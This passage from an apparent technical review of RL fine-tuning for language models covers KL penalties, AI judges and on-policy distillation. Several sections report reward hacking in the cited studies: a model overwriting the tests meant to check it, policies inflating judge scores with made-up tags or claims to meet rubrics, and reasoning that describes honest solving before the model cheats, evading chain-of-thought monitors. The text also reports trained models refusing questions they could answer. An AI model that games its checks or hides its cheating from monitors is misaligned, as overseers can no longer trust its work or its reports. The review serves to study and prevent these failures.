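Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that keeping a policy close to a model trained to predict human text constrains it much less than keeping it close to the people themselves. Suppose people never take some action, but the model gives it a probability of 0.001. A policy that takes the action with the same probability adds nothing to its KL divergence from the model, even though its KL divergence from the people is infinite.

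In unfamiliar situations, good predictors have to give such actions some probability, because the training data does not rule them out. Cohen and colleagues analyse an ideal Bayesian predictor that gives each possible explanation of the data a prior weight of 2^(−length), where length is the size in bits of the shortest program for it. Any explanation that fits the data so far can be modified by adding the rule "once this new kind of event happens, maximise the reward". The modified explanation fits equally well because the event has not happened yet. If the rule takes 20 extra bits, the predictor must give the modified explanation at least 2^(−20) of the original's weight. A policy that follows the rule therefore diverges from the predictor by at most about 20 × ln 2, or 14 nats, over its whole lifetime.

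More training data barely helps, because the simplest event that has never happened becomes more complex only extremely slowly as data is added. The theorem concerns an idealised predictor, and the danger also depends on the assumption that near-maximal reward is harmful in the task.

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with the base version of Mixtral-8x7B. A policy played a teacher and earned reward when a simulated student replied in a positive tone. A hard limit kept the KL for each conversation below 10 or 20 nats. With 20 nats, the policy learned to say nothing. The student's silence counted as neutral, so mutual silence was a reliable source of reward. Most of the KL came from the first few empty replies, after which the base model itself predicted more silence. GPT-3.5 preferred the base model's conversations to the 20-nat policy's in 89% of comparisons, and to the 10-nat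 policy's in 85%.

Lengthening the conversations under the same total budget lowered the KL per token, but silence remained as frequent with the 10-nat budget and became more frequent with the 20-nat budget. A low average KL per token is therefore poor evidence that behaviour has barely changed. The 4,000-token response from the section on setting β averages only 0.05 nats per token, but its total is 200 nats, ten times the larger budget here.

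To remedy this, Cohen and colleagues propose a cautious reference model. It gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any sufficiently plausible explanation of the people's behaviour. If three explanations give an action probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.001, the cautious model gives it 0.001. The probabilities then sum to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the model asks a person for help. If the true explanation is among the plausible ones, a limit on KL divergence from this reference is at least as strict as the same limit on divergence from the people themselves. No one can compute the ideal version, and Cohen and colleagues leave open how to approximate it.

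### Other ways to measure distance

Some alternatives are worse than KL. A 1% limit on total variation, the total probability that moves from some responses to others, lets a policy move 1% of its probability to any response, even one the reference model would never produce. The KL penalty for that move would be infinite.

The chi-squared divergence is stricter about rare responses. It is

Σ policy's probability² ÷ reference's probability − 1

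and satisfies

increase in average error ≤ √(chi-squared × variance of the error under the reference)

In the one-in-a-million example, the chi-squared divergence is 1.0, about 170 times the KL. The error's variance under the reference model is 100, so the bound on the increase in average error is 10, which matches the actual increase. A chi-squared penalty protects against any error with finite variance, including many heavy-tailed ones. But the t^(−1.5) tail in the table has infinite variance, and errors of a million can raise the average error by 10 with a chi-squared divergence of only 0.1.

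The chi-squared penalty's extra strictness also applies to good responses. Raising the probability of a correct solution from one in a thousand to one in two produces a KL divergence of 2.8 nats but a chi-squared divergence of 249. A chi-squared penalty is therefore better suited to refining common behaviour when the reward may be unreliable than to learning rare solutions.

For agents that act in an environment, Laidlaw and colleagues, cited by Kwa and colleagues, propose penalising changes in the states an agent visits rather than in its actions. Suppose an agent's first choice leads to one of two separate parts of a system, and 99 routine steps follow. The reference model enters the second part 1% of the time, while the policy does so 90% of the time. That choice adds 3.8 nats to the KL divergence, which is only 0.04 per step averaged over the run, although the policy spends most of its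 time in a part the reference model rarely enters. A penalty on visited states counts the full 3.8 nats. The difference matters less in single-response text generation, because the state is the text so far and the total KL already covers it. Kwa and colleagues' result about heavy-tailed errors also applies to a KL penalty on visited states.

### Penalising sharp changes in reward

All these penalties leave the faulty reward in place. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls KL control a "last-resort hedge" for this reason and favours correcting the reward. One way to do so is to retrain the reward model on the policy's latest responses. Under the optimistic assumptions that Gao and colleagues' constants stay the same after each retraining and that the distances d add up, retraining four times on the way to the original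 peak would multiply the true gain there by 1 + ln 4, or about 2.4.

Ackermann and colleagues instead steer training toward responses on which the existing reward is more accurate. They assume that true quality changes gradually between similar responses, so a narrow peak in the measured reward is probably an error. Their gradient regularisation maximises

reward − γ × (length of the reward's gradient)²

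where γ sets the strength. At each step, the program computes the gradient, moves the parameters slightly along it, computes a second gradient and uses the difference to favour flatter regions. In their mathematics runs this made an update two and a half times as long, but it still took far less time than generating the responses. It also needs no reference model.

The table compares the method against a KL penalty on Qwen2.5 models. GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the AlpacaFarm preferences and also judged the final responses. For GSM8K, the reward came from either an answer checker or a 1.5-billion-parameter AI judge that was given the correct answer. The table gives true accuracy for GSM8K.

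| Task and policy size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlpacaFarm, 0.5B | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| AlpacaFarm, 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| AlpacaFarm, 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| GSM8K with checker, 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| GSM8K with checker, 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
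| GSM8K with AI judge, 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| GSM8K with AI judge, 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The KL penalty helped in every run that used a learned reward or an AI judge, but in neither of the two runs that used a checker. The most extreme case was the 1.5B model trained with a judge, whose accuracy collapsed to 1.9% without the penalty. Policies trained without the penalty had learned to get undeservedly high scores from the judge by adding unnecessary brackets and made-up HTML tags.

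Gradient regularisation did better than the KL penalty in all seven rows. The AlpacaFarm comparison is the fairest because the team searched for the best strength for each method. When they repeated the 1.5B experiment with new reward models, gradient regularisation's advantage was largest with the weaker ones, while reference resets did slightly better with the strongest.

These results come from the group that proposed the method, which tested it on models of at most 3 billion parameters. The theory assumes continuous actions, whereas tokens are discrete. Ackermann and colleagues point out that the method could favour a broad region where the reward is consistently wrong. Because the method does not limit distance from the starting model, it does not directly protect against losing old skills. The method is worth comparing with a tuned KL penalty, especially when the reward model is weak.

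### Automatic checkers

A checker that returns 0 or 1 cannot have heavy-tailed errors, but it can still reward behaviour it was not meant to reward. In a coding environment built for *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, Qwen3-4B could earn reward by overwriting the tests meant to evaluate it.

A reference penalty does little against an exploit that earns the same reward as an honest solution. If the reference model uses the exploit once in a thousand attempts, a policy can use it every time with a divergence of ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. At β = 0.02, the penalty is 0.14, much less than the exploit's reward of 1. The penalty also takes no account of whether a solution is honest. If the reference model cheats twice as often as it solves the problem honestly, the optimal policy does too, because both earn the same reward.

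Even when the checker grades answers correctly, training can improve a model on some questions and make it worse on others. Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1.5B model on MATH without regularisation and grouped the questions by how well the original model answered them. Between updates 250 and 1,000, accuracy rose from 87.0% to 87.9% on the easiest group but fell from 15.2% to 14.3% on the hardest. With gradient regularisation, accuracy improved on both groups.

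UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, studied cheating under a reference penalty in *Preliminary investigation: KL penalties in RL can increase CoT unfaithfulness* (2026). The researchers told 32-billion-parameter models about three ways to cheat on coding tests and asked the models not to use them. The models could solve fewer than 2% of the problems honestly. They learned to cheat both without a penalty and with a penalty of β = 0.02.

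### Whether reasoning stays readable and honest

The penalty did change what the models wrote before cheating. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* first reported that models trained with a penalty reasoned about solving the problem properly and then cheated. In UK AISI's follow-up, this mismatch was consistently more common with the penalty across three runs of Olmo-3-32B. For Qwen2.5-32B, the rate was about 70% without the penalty and close to 100% with it, based on one run of each.

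The researchers attribute the mismatch to exploits simple enough to use without writing any reasoning about them. They argue that the reward then gives the model no reason to mention the exploit, while the penalty pulls its reasoning back toward the reference model's honest problem-solving. Applying the penalty only to the final code roughly halved the mismatch. A small penalty for misleading reasoning nearly eliminated it, although training on the reasoning directly may teach a model to satisfy the monitor. However, the models that reasoned openly about cheating also showed about three times as much misaligned behaviour in other tests.

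Dropping the penalty doesn't guarantee honest reasoning either. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three models with an objective that has no KL term. The rewards favoured overlong answers, biased judgements or code that failed some of its tests. A monitor reading the reasoning flagged only 18% of the cheating responses. The prompts probably explain much of the difference from UK AISI's results. UK AISI's prompts described the exploits, whereas Yan and Hewitt's described only the intended task, and their models mostly reasoned about what the prompt mentioned. Adding an automatically generated description of the actual reward to the prompt during training improved monitoring by 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure.

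Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, trained models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K. They measured how readable the models' reasoning was by having other models predict each answer from part of it. The task was hard for Llama and Gemma, and their reasoning was harder to follow when they learned from a checker's reward than when they learned from written solutions, even at similar accuracy. There was almost no difference for Qwen, which could already solve many of the problems.

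Sullivan and Koller also prove that any limit on drift from human language limits the achievable reward. They measure drift as the forward KL from people's reasoning and answers to the policy's. This makes the theorem less worrying than it sounds, because drift can grow even when only the answers change. Suppose people answer a question correctly half the time, and a policy keeps their reasoning unchanged but answers correctly 99% of the time. The drift is 1.6 nats, and at 99.9% it is 2.8. It grows without bound as accuracy approaches 100%, although the reasoning is still readable. Sullivan and Koller reply that reasoning which leads to a different answer has changed its meaning. They did not test how much a practical limit would reduce reward.

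A penalty can also preserve reasoning that doesn't improve performance. In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026), rewarding the log-probability of reference answers on tasks with no automatic checker shrank the reasoning to about ten tokens. A stronger KL penalty or a penalty for short reasoning stabilised its length, but the models performed only as well as ones trained by ordinary fine-tuning.

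### What a KL budget can certify

A measured KL does give a firm guarantee about any class of responses whose probability under the reference model is known. If that probability is q and the policy's is p, then

p × ln(p ÷ q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) ÷ (1 − q)) ≤ KL

where KL is the total for the whole response, averaged over prompts. Solving for p gives the highest probability the policy can have:

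| Probability under the reference | KL of 0.1 nats | KL of 1 nat | KL of 10 nats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One in a million | 1.2% | 9.5% | 76% |
| One in a billion | 0.7% | 5.9% | 52% |
| One in a trillion | 0.5% | 4.3% | 39% |

At a KL of 10 nats, one of Ziegler and colleagues' targets, the guarantee is nearly useless even for extremely rare behaviour. The behaviour's actual probability may be far lower than the guaranteed limit, but the KL alone isn't enough to establish this. At 0.1 nats the guarantee is useful, but the model has little room to learn.

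The result is similar when the reward error is bounded. If the error can vary by at most 1, a KL of K nats can raise its average by at most √(K ÷ 2). This limit is 0.22 at 0.1 nats and reaches 1, the error's whole range, at 2 nats. Beyond 2 nats, only evidence about the particular reward, such as held-out human judgements, can show that a policy is still improving.

The guarantee also depends on how accurately q is estimated. To show with 95% confidence that the reference model produces a behaviour less than once in a million responses, a team needs about 3 million samples with no examples of the behaviour, and a reliable way to recognise it. The samples have to come from the kinds of prompt the policy will face, because a KL measured on familiar prompts puts no limit on what the policy does with unfamiliar ones. An average KL of 0.1 nats can also include 10 nats on one prompt in a hundred,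 so a team that relies on a KL limit should check the largest values as well as the mean.

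## Reward from an AI judge

An AI judge can score every response a policy generates, which people rarely can. A run with 64 prompts per step, eight responses per prompt and 400 steps produces 204,800 responses. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. However, a single judge tends to repeat the same mistake on similar responses, and the policy can learn to exploit it, whereas some of the mistakes that different people make cancel out. If the judge is the same model as the teacher or the reference, the reward and the divergence penalty can also share the same errors.

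### Preference labels or direct scores

The older form of RLAIF keeps the reward model of RLHF but trains it on an AI model's preferences. Lee and colleagues asked PaLM 2 Large which of two responses was better and recorded the probabilities it gave to the answers "1" and "2". The order of the responses affected the result, so they asked in both orders and averaged the probabilities. A 70% preference became a label of 0.7. They then trained a smaller reward model on these labels and used it to score the policy's responses.

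As in RLHF, this reward model becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from its starting point. In the second form, the judge rates each new response directly from 1 to 10. The program averages the ten possible ratings, weighted by the judge's probabilities, and rescales the result to between −1 and 1. If the judge gives 50% probability to a rating of 8, 30% to 7 and 20% to 4, the average is 6.9 and the reward is 0.31. One point on the judge's scale changes the reward by 0.22, which offsets 2.2 nats of divergence at β = 0.1.

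Human evaluators compared the resulting policies:

| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward model from AI labels, against the supervised model | 71% | 63% |
| Reward model from human labels, against the supervised model | 73% | 64% |
| AI labels against human labels | 50% | 52% |
| Direct scoring against the supervised model | 74% | 66% |

Direct scoring did well even though its judge was only as large as the policy. In the dialogue task, the judge was the checkpoint the policy started from. A model can therefore improve by learning from its own judgements, at least over a moderate amount of training.

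### The first combination of distillation and AI feedback

Agarwal and colleagues were, as far as they knew, the first to distil a language model and train it on a reward at the same time. Their objective is

(1 − α) × average reward − α × divergence from the teacher

Dividing the objective by 1 − α gives the usual form with β = α ÷ (1 − α), so α = 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 correspond to β = 0.11, 1 and 9. At α = 1, the objective contains only the distillation term.

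These weights are less strict than they look. The divergence is an average per token, and it is a generalised Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares both models with a mixture of 90% teacher and 10% student:

0.9 × KL(teacher ‖ mixture) + 0.1 × KL(student ‖ mixture)

This divergence never exceeds 0.33 nats, and for similar models it is about 0.09 times the KL divergence. For a 64-token summary, the maximum length, α = 0.5 therefore acts like a β of about 0.0014 on the total KL. This is close to the 0.002 that Xu and colleagues later used with a mathematics checker.

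Agarwal and colleagues trained a student model, T5-base (250 million parameters), to summarise news articles, with T5-XL (about 3 billion) as the teacher. Both had already learned from human-written summaries. The reward was a score for how well the article supported the summary, given by a still larger model, T5-XXL, trained to judge whether one text follows from another. This reward was taken from *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (Roit, Ferret and colleagues, 2023). Agarwal and colleagues measured summary quality by ROUGE-2, the overlap in two-word sequences with a human-written summary. Before this training, T5-base scored 17.9 and the teacher 22.

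As α rose, ROUGE-2 rose and the gain in factual consistency shrank. The combined runs produced more consistent summaries than the teacher, which is 12 times larger than the student. They also scored higher on ROUGE-2 than a run that used the same reward but kept the student close to its own starting model.

Matching a teacher trained on human summaries counteracted a weakness in the reward. A summary that copies a sentence from an article is certain to follow from that article, and Roit and colleagues warn that this reward can make summaries less informative or more extractive. The experiment is weaker evidence about consistency than about quality, because the measure of consistency appears to be the reward itself.

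### Rubrics for the judge and the teacher

AI feedback began with pairwise preferences and has since spread to rubrics, as Lambert recounts. A rubric lists the criteria for one question, with positive weights for requirements and negative weights for faults. The judge decides which criteria apply to a response, and

reward = sum of the weights that apply ÷ sum of the positive weights

Suppose a rubric has three requirements with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and one fault with a weight of −4. A response that meets the first two requirements but commits the fault scores (5 + 3 − 4) ÷ 10 = 0.4. That score doesn't show which criteria the response failed. A teacher with the rubric in its prompt can supply some of that detail at every token.

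Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *RELAY*, add such a teacher to GRPO through a forward-KL loss with a weight of 0.01. The teacher is a frozen copy of the starting model, which also serves as the reference for a separate penalty. It supervises only about half the tokens, mainly those in responses that score above their group's average. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model supplied the rewards, and GPT-5.1 graded the final models. These are the scores of a 1.7-billion-parameter student on medical questions:

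| Training | Score out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| None | 34.9 |
| Distillation alone | 40.2 |
| GRPO alone | 42.2 |
| Both, teacher kept throughout | 44.2 |
| Both, teacher removed at step 171 | 46.8 |

The program removed the teacher once the distillation loss had almost stopped falling. In a separate test, Zheng and colleagues continued one checkpoint in four ways from step 200. Near the end of training, the model had gained 5.1 points with the teacher removed, 4.1 with the teacher's weight cut to 0.003, and 2.9 with the teacher unchanged. This agrees with the earlier evidence that a teacher is most useful early on, although each setting was run only once.

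In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) first distill from a larger teacher that has the rubric in its prompt, then train on the reward. On health questions, their 7-billion-parameter Qwen student scored 0.673, compared with 0.583 for the reward alone and 0.582 for distillation alone.

Their comparison run shows how a policy can exploit a rubric judge. It began with fine-tuning on answers the teacher had written with the rubric in its prompt. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning on science questions, 75% of its responses contained suspicious phrases, such as a claim to meet the rubric's criteria, compared with 1.7% for the student that had started with distillation. Wang and colleagues then had the same judge regrade the flagged responses and told it to give no credit for such claims. The average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404 for the comparison run and from 0.894 to 0.889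 for the distilled student. The teacher's answers may have taught the comparison student to write about the rubric, so the result doesn't prove that distillation prevents exploitation in general.

*Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) builds its rubric by comparing the teacher's responses with the student's, so it works without the teacher's token probabilities. But because the teacher sets the standard for the judge, the rubric is unlikely to penalise faults that the teacher and student share.

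### When the judge and the teacher err together

The divergence from a teacher can check the reward only where the teacher and the judge make different mistakes. Suppose a prompt has one sound response and one flawed one, and the judge scores the flawed one higher by 0.2. At β = 0.1, the reward multiplies the flawed response's odds by e², or 7.4:

| | Flawed response under the teacher | Flawed response at the optimum | KL from the teacher |
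| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teacher doesn't share the judge's error | 2% | 13% | 0.14 nats |
| Teacher shares it | 60% | 92% | 0.26 nats |

The KL is small in both cases, so it gives little warning of the second one.

Two models with the same weights or training data are more likely to share errors. In the extreme case, the judge scores a response by its probability under the teacher's weights, much as in Tomihari and Sato's analysis. Training then strengthens whatever the teacher already favoured and adds no outside information.

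In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) used Qwen3-4B as both policy and judge. The model answered school mathematics problems without written reasoning, judged its own answers, and learned through DPO to favour the ones it had accepted. The share of its own answers that it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed near 20%. DPO's implicit penalty for diverging from the starting model didn't prevent this.

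Judges from other model families accepted many of the same errors. Training raised Llama-3.1-8B's acceptance rate for wrong answers from 48% to 57% and Gemma-3-12B's from 76% to 92%, although neither model was used in training. A panel that required all three families to agree still accepted 55% of wrong answers.

Making the judge commit to its own answer before using the policy's answer cut its acceptance of wrong answers from 72% to 1.2%. Such a judge accepts a wrong answer only if it independently makes the same mistake, so its false acceptances can't exceed its own error rate, which was 7% on these problems. The method needs a judge that can solve the task. The danger is also smaller when the policy is usually right. With written reasoning and a starting accuracy of 84%, acceptance exceeded accuracy by only 9 points after training.

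In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) studied which of a judge's errors spread to new questions. Their models answered factual questions or replied "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an answer the judge accepted, 0 for one it rejected and 0.5 for "I don't know", and the reference penalty had a coefficient of β = 0.2. One strict judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. After training, Llama-3.1-8B replied "I don't know" to 98% of new questions about former-state capitals it had known before training. It still knew most of them, because it named 94% of the refused capitals correctly when Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know".

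Judges' errors about single answers hardly spread to new questions. Judges accepted their own students' wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did on training questions, but only 3 points more often on new ones.

The reward scale probably explains why the penalty didn't prevent the refusals. In a group that contains only rejected answers and abstentions, the standard deviation of the rewards is at most 0.25. Standard GRPO divides by this standard deviation, so the reward gap of 0.5 becomes an advantage gap of at least 2, which is enough to offset 10 nats of divergence at β = 0.2.

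### Teacher hacking

A student can also exploit a teacher's errors even when training uses no reward. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, define teacher hacking as a student getting closer to its teacher while moving away from the true target. To measure this, they used an "oracle" model as the true target. The teacher learned from the oracle's responses and the student learned from the teacher, so they could track the student's KL divergence from both the teacher and the oracle.

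In one experiment, T5-large taught T5-base to summarise articles. With a fixed set of teacher-written responses and up to 50 passes through the data, the student kept getting closer to the teacher. Its divergence from the oracle fell at first and then rose. Changing the data altered the outcome:

| Training data | Effect |
| --- | --- |
| New responses for every batch, from the teacher or the student | No teacher hacking |
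| Fixed responses, one to three passes | No visible harm |
| Fixed responses, two or three per prompt instead of one | Less teacher hacking |
| Same number of responses, but fewer prompts | More teacher hacking |

Tiapkin and colleagues conclude that diverse data is the main protection against teacher hacking. They also found a warning sign that can be measured without an oracle, by plotting divergence from the teacher against training time on logarithmic axes. The plot was a straight line when training used fresh responses, but with fixed responses it departed from that line when teacher hacking began.

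Fresh samples don't remove every way to exploit a teacher. In *Mismatch Matters*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) distilled Qwen3 models on mathematics using the student's own samples. The share of responses with repetitive loops rose from 17% to 48%, and one response repeated "I hope it is correct" 149 times. Sixteen repetitions cut the KL between student and teacher by a factor of 63, which quantifies the weakness that Gu and colleagues had reported. Tiapkin and colleagues may not have found the problem because short summaries leave little room for such loops. A task reward can help, since a checker usually gives no reward to a response that loops until it reaches the length limit.

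### Choosing and checking a judge

It is safer to use separate models for the judge and the teacher, preferably from different families. Zhou's results show that this isn't enough, so the judge should also have information that the policy and teacher lack. In *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026), the judge's prompt includes a source passage that the policy's prompt omits. In Yue and Vance's experiments, students trained by a judge with the reference answer refused no questions about capitals of former states when they had known the answer. If memory allows only one model for both roles, giving the judge a source or a reference answer matters even more.

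The judge's reward and the teacher penalty should both be computed on responses from the current policy. This favours having the judge score responses directly, or regularly retraining the reward model on recent responses. If the teacher's text has to come from a fixed set, one to three passes over it are safer than many, and for the same budget, more prompts are better than more responses per prompt.

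People should also grade a sample of the policy's latest responses, including some that the judge scored highly. The sample should exclude any examples used to tune the judge's prompt. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports a judge that agreed with human labels on 80% of the 15 cases used for tuning, but on only 51.9% of the full set of 54.

A small sample can expose a failure as large as the one Zhou reported, where the judge accepted 94% of answers and only 20% were right. Narrow failures need a more deliberate search. Former-state capitals made up 17 of Yue and Vance's 750 training questions, so a random sample of 200 would contain about five. Overall accuracy and abstention rates didn't reveal the problem, and a majority vote of five judges caused the same loss. People have a better chance of finding such a problem if they sample each kind of question separately and check refusals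 as well as answers.

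## Signs of a bad balance, and what to change

A run can fail while its loss curve looks healthy. When Cui, Yan and colleagues distilled Qwen3-4B into Qwen3-1.7B-Base in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the loss converged as smoothly as in a successful run, but the share of the student's answers to competition problems that hit the length limit rose from 4.1% to 99.4%. A falling KL is not reliable evidence of progress either. Yang, Zhang and colleagues found in *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) that when students trained only on problems they had failed, their KL from the teacher kept falling but accuracy dropped in all eight configurations.

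### What to log

| Measurement | Why it is needed |
| --- | --- |
| Task reward, before any penalty | The combined objective can rise while the reward falls |
| Held-out quality | Tells real gains from exploitation of the reward |
| KL from each anchor, per token | Comparable between short and long responses |
| KL from each anchor, per response | Determines the size of the penalty |
| Entropy | Indicates how much the policy still explores |
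| Response length, truncation and repetition | Catches collapses that the loss hides |
| Share of groups with uniform rewards | These groups give no reward signal |
| Gradient norm of each term, including its weight | Identifies which term drives the update |
| Gap between sampling and training software | A large gap makes the other figures unreliable |

Held-out tests and separate gradient norms take extra computation, so measuring them every ten or twenty steps is enough. The other metrics belong in the log at every step. In the runs reported in *Demystifying OPD* (Luo, Chuang and colleagues, 2026), the share of truncated responses jumped from between a quarter and a half to nearly all within about 30 steps. The paper counts a response as truncated if it reaches the length limit without an end token, and as repetitive if its last 10,000 characters compress more than tenfold.

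The gradient norm of the whole loss is ambiguous, because a small value can mean that both terms are weak or that they are strong and opposed. The separate norms settle this:

cosine = (total² − reward² − KL²) ÷ (2 × reward × KL)

A cosine near −1 between the reward and penalty gradients means the two terms cancel. Sampling noise inflates every gradient norm, so the program should add up gradients over several batches before measuring their norms. If a controller adjusts β, the program should also log β.

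### From symptom to remedy

| Symptom | Measurement that identifies the cause | Likely cause | What to change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward flat, KL from reference near zero | Most groups have uniform rewards | No reward signal | Use easier prompts, or distil first |
| | Mixed groups, gradients cancel | β too large | Cut β about threefold |
| | Mixed groups, reward gradient dominates | Updates too small | Raise the learning rate |
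| Reward rises, held-out quality falls | People reject high-scoring training responses | Faulty reward | Stop earlier or raise β, then repair the reward |
| | Good answers on training prompts only | Too many passes over too few prompts | Add prompts |
| | Only unrelated skills decline | Forgetting | Lower the learning rate, then try a reference penalty |
| Entropy collapses | A few very negative log-ratios dominate | Teacher term | Clip the log-ratios |
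| | Reward gradient dominates | Reward term | Use clip-higher or a small reference penalty |
| | Large sampler–trainer gap | Software mismatch | Use a more precise sampler |
| Length inflates | Accuracy rises, little truncation | Useful reasoning | Nothing |
| | Very negative log-ratio on the end token | Models use different end tokens | Align or mask them |
| Repetition | Repeated tokens have high log-ratios | Exploitation of the teacher | Mask truncated responses |
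| | Repetitive responses earn high reward | Exploitation of the reward | Repair the reward |
| Sudden KL spike | Sampler–trainer gap spikes too | Stale or imprecise sampler | Synchronise the weights, check precision |
| | Gap steady, gradient norm spiked just before | Oversized update | Clip gradients |
| Student stuck just below its teacher | KL from teacher near zero | Little left to copy | Cut the teacher's weight, train on the reward |
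| | KL high, all gradients small | Weak learning signal | Choose a closer teacher |
| | KL high, gradients strong and opposed | Teacher term cancels the reward | Lower β |

If the model loses skills, the cause may be the learning rate rather than β. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) found that the learning rate was the strongest predictor of forgetting. If the KL grows no matter how large β is, the loss may be using a biased KL estimator.

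### Length exploitation

*Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways for a student to raise its average log-ratio without reasoning better. The student can pad a wrong solution with filler. If the solution has 500 tokens whose log-ratios total −100, the average is −0.2, but adding 4,500 filler tokens with log-ratios near zero brings it to about −0.02. The student can also write a confident opening and stop before the difficult steps. Both occurred in the paper's runs, and the average log-ratio rose while accuracy fell.

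Dilution doesn't fully explain padding, because the usual update scores each token by its own log-ratio and doesn't reward filler for improving the average. Luo and colleagues found that repeated tokens had higher log-ratios than other tokens throughout training, which is a more direct incentive to pad. After the collapse, repeated tokens made up about 30% of the text, and their average advantage was four to nine times that of the rest.

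Wang and colleagues tested two fixes. Clipping limits each log-ratio to a fixed range, while log-scale compression replaces it with

sign(ℓ) × ln(1 + |ℓ|)

which turns −12 into −2.6 but barely changes −0.1. These are average scores for Qwen3-1.7B-Base on seven mathematics benchmarks, with teachers that had been through GRPO:

| Teacher | Plain distillation | Clipping | Compression |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
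| Qwen3-1.7B | 28.1% | 28.6% | 30.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 26.7% | 28.1% | 26.8% |

Wang and colleagues suggest that extreme log-ratios from a distant teacher are mostly noise, which clipping removes but compression preserves. The gains are modest, and none of these runs included a task reward. Which fix works better depends on the teacher, so both are worth a short trial.

A simpler cause of some length inflation is a mismatch between the special tokens that the teacher and student use to end a response. Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) found this in *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers* when they distilled Qwen3-8B into Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Training suppressed the student's end token, but the student almost never sampled the teacher's, so it stopped finishing its answers. Aligning the two tokens, or masking the gradient at the end token, fixed the problem.

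The same mismatch may have contributed to the collapse in Cui and colleagues' run, which used the same student and another Qwen3 teacher. A response that hits the length limit never contains the penalised end token. Dropping such responses from the loss raised average accuracy from 10.2% to 13.2%. Starting from a fine-tuned student, which had probably learned the teacher's end token, gave 16.4%. A reference penalty with a weight of 0.001, active throughout, did not prevent the collapse. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, a reference penalty raised accuracy only from 28.0% to 29.7%, whereas adding training on written solutions raised it to 35.7%.

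Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation*, identify three weaknesses of distillation from sampled tokens:

- Most log-ratios are negative, so a few positive ones, often on filler words, have too much influence.
- The teacher can give high probability to repetitive loops, as in Gu and colleagues' experiments.
- The two models may split the same text, such as a tag that opens the reasoning, into different tokens.

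Masking special tokens raised the student's average on five benchmarks from 36.4% to 40.7%, but 3.3 of those 4.3 points come from five extra correct answers on AIME 2024. The full method scored 41.7% even without masking. It compares the student and teacher on the teacher's 32 most likely tokens, rescales both sets of probabilities, and samples only from the most likely tokens that together hold 90% of the probability.

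Cui and colleagues' diagnosis suggests that, before training, a team can sample responses from the student, rank them by average log-ratio, and inspect the top tenth. In the run that collapsed, those responses were unusually long and repetitive even before the first update. Passing this check is little evidence that training will succeed, since Li and colleagues' unsuccessful 7B teacher recognised correct answers as well as the successful one did.

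### A student that stops short of its teacher

*Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared larger teachers with teachers made by training the student further with reinforcement learning. Students closed 71% and 77% of the accuracy gap with the further-trained teachers, but only 13% to 48% with the larger ones. With the larger teachers, the loss also stopped falling early. By then, the squared gradient norm divided by twice the loss had dropped about tenfold, while over 60% of the loss remained.

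Fine-tuning on the teacher's responses first did not help. Final accuracies in two pairs were 40.2% and 22.6% with it, and 42.7% and 22.7% without it. This contradicts Li and colleagues' result, so a closer teacher may be a better first remedy than more fine-tuning.

Zhang and colleagues suggest switching to the forward KL where the student gives too little probability to the teacher's likely tokens. An update on a sampled token changes its probability p roughly in proportion to p × (1 − p)², so rarely sampled tokens receive only a weak correction. The switch raised average mathematics accuracy by 1.4 to 2.5 points.

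### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

Most systems generate responses with fast inference software and compute updates with separate training software. Even with identical weights, the two programs assign slightly different probabilities, because they round numbers and order calculations differently. Storing the sampler's numbers in 8 or 4 bits widens the gap, as do out-of-date weights. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Training-Inference Mismatch Can On-Policy Distillation Tolerate?*, measure it as the average over sampled tokens of

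ln(sampler's probability ÷ trainer's probability)

One team's standard setup had an average gap of 0.0008 nats per token, but an average can hide extreme cases. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports differences in a token's probability as large as 1.0, so the maximum is worth logging too.

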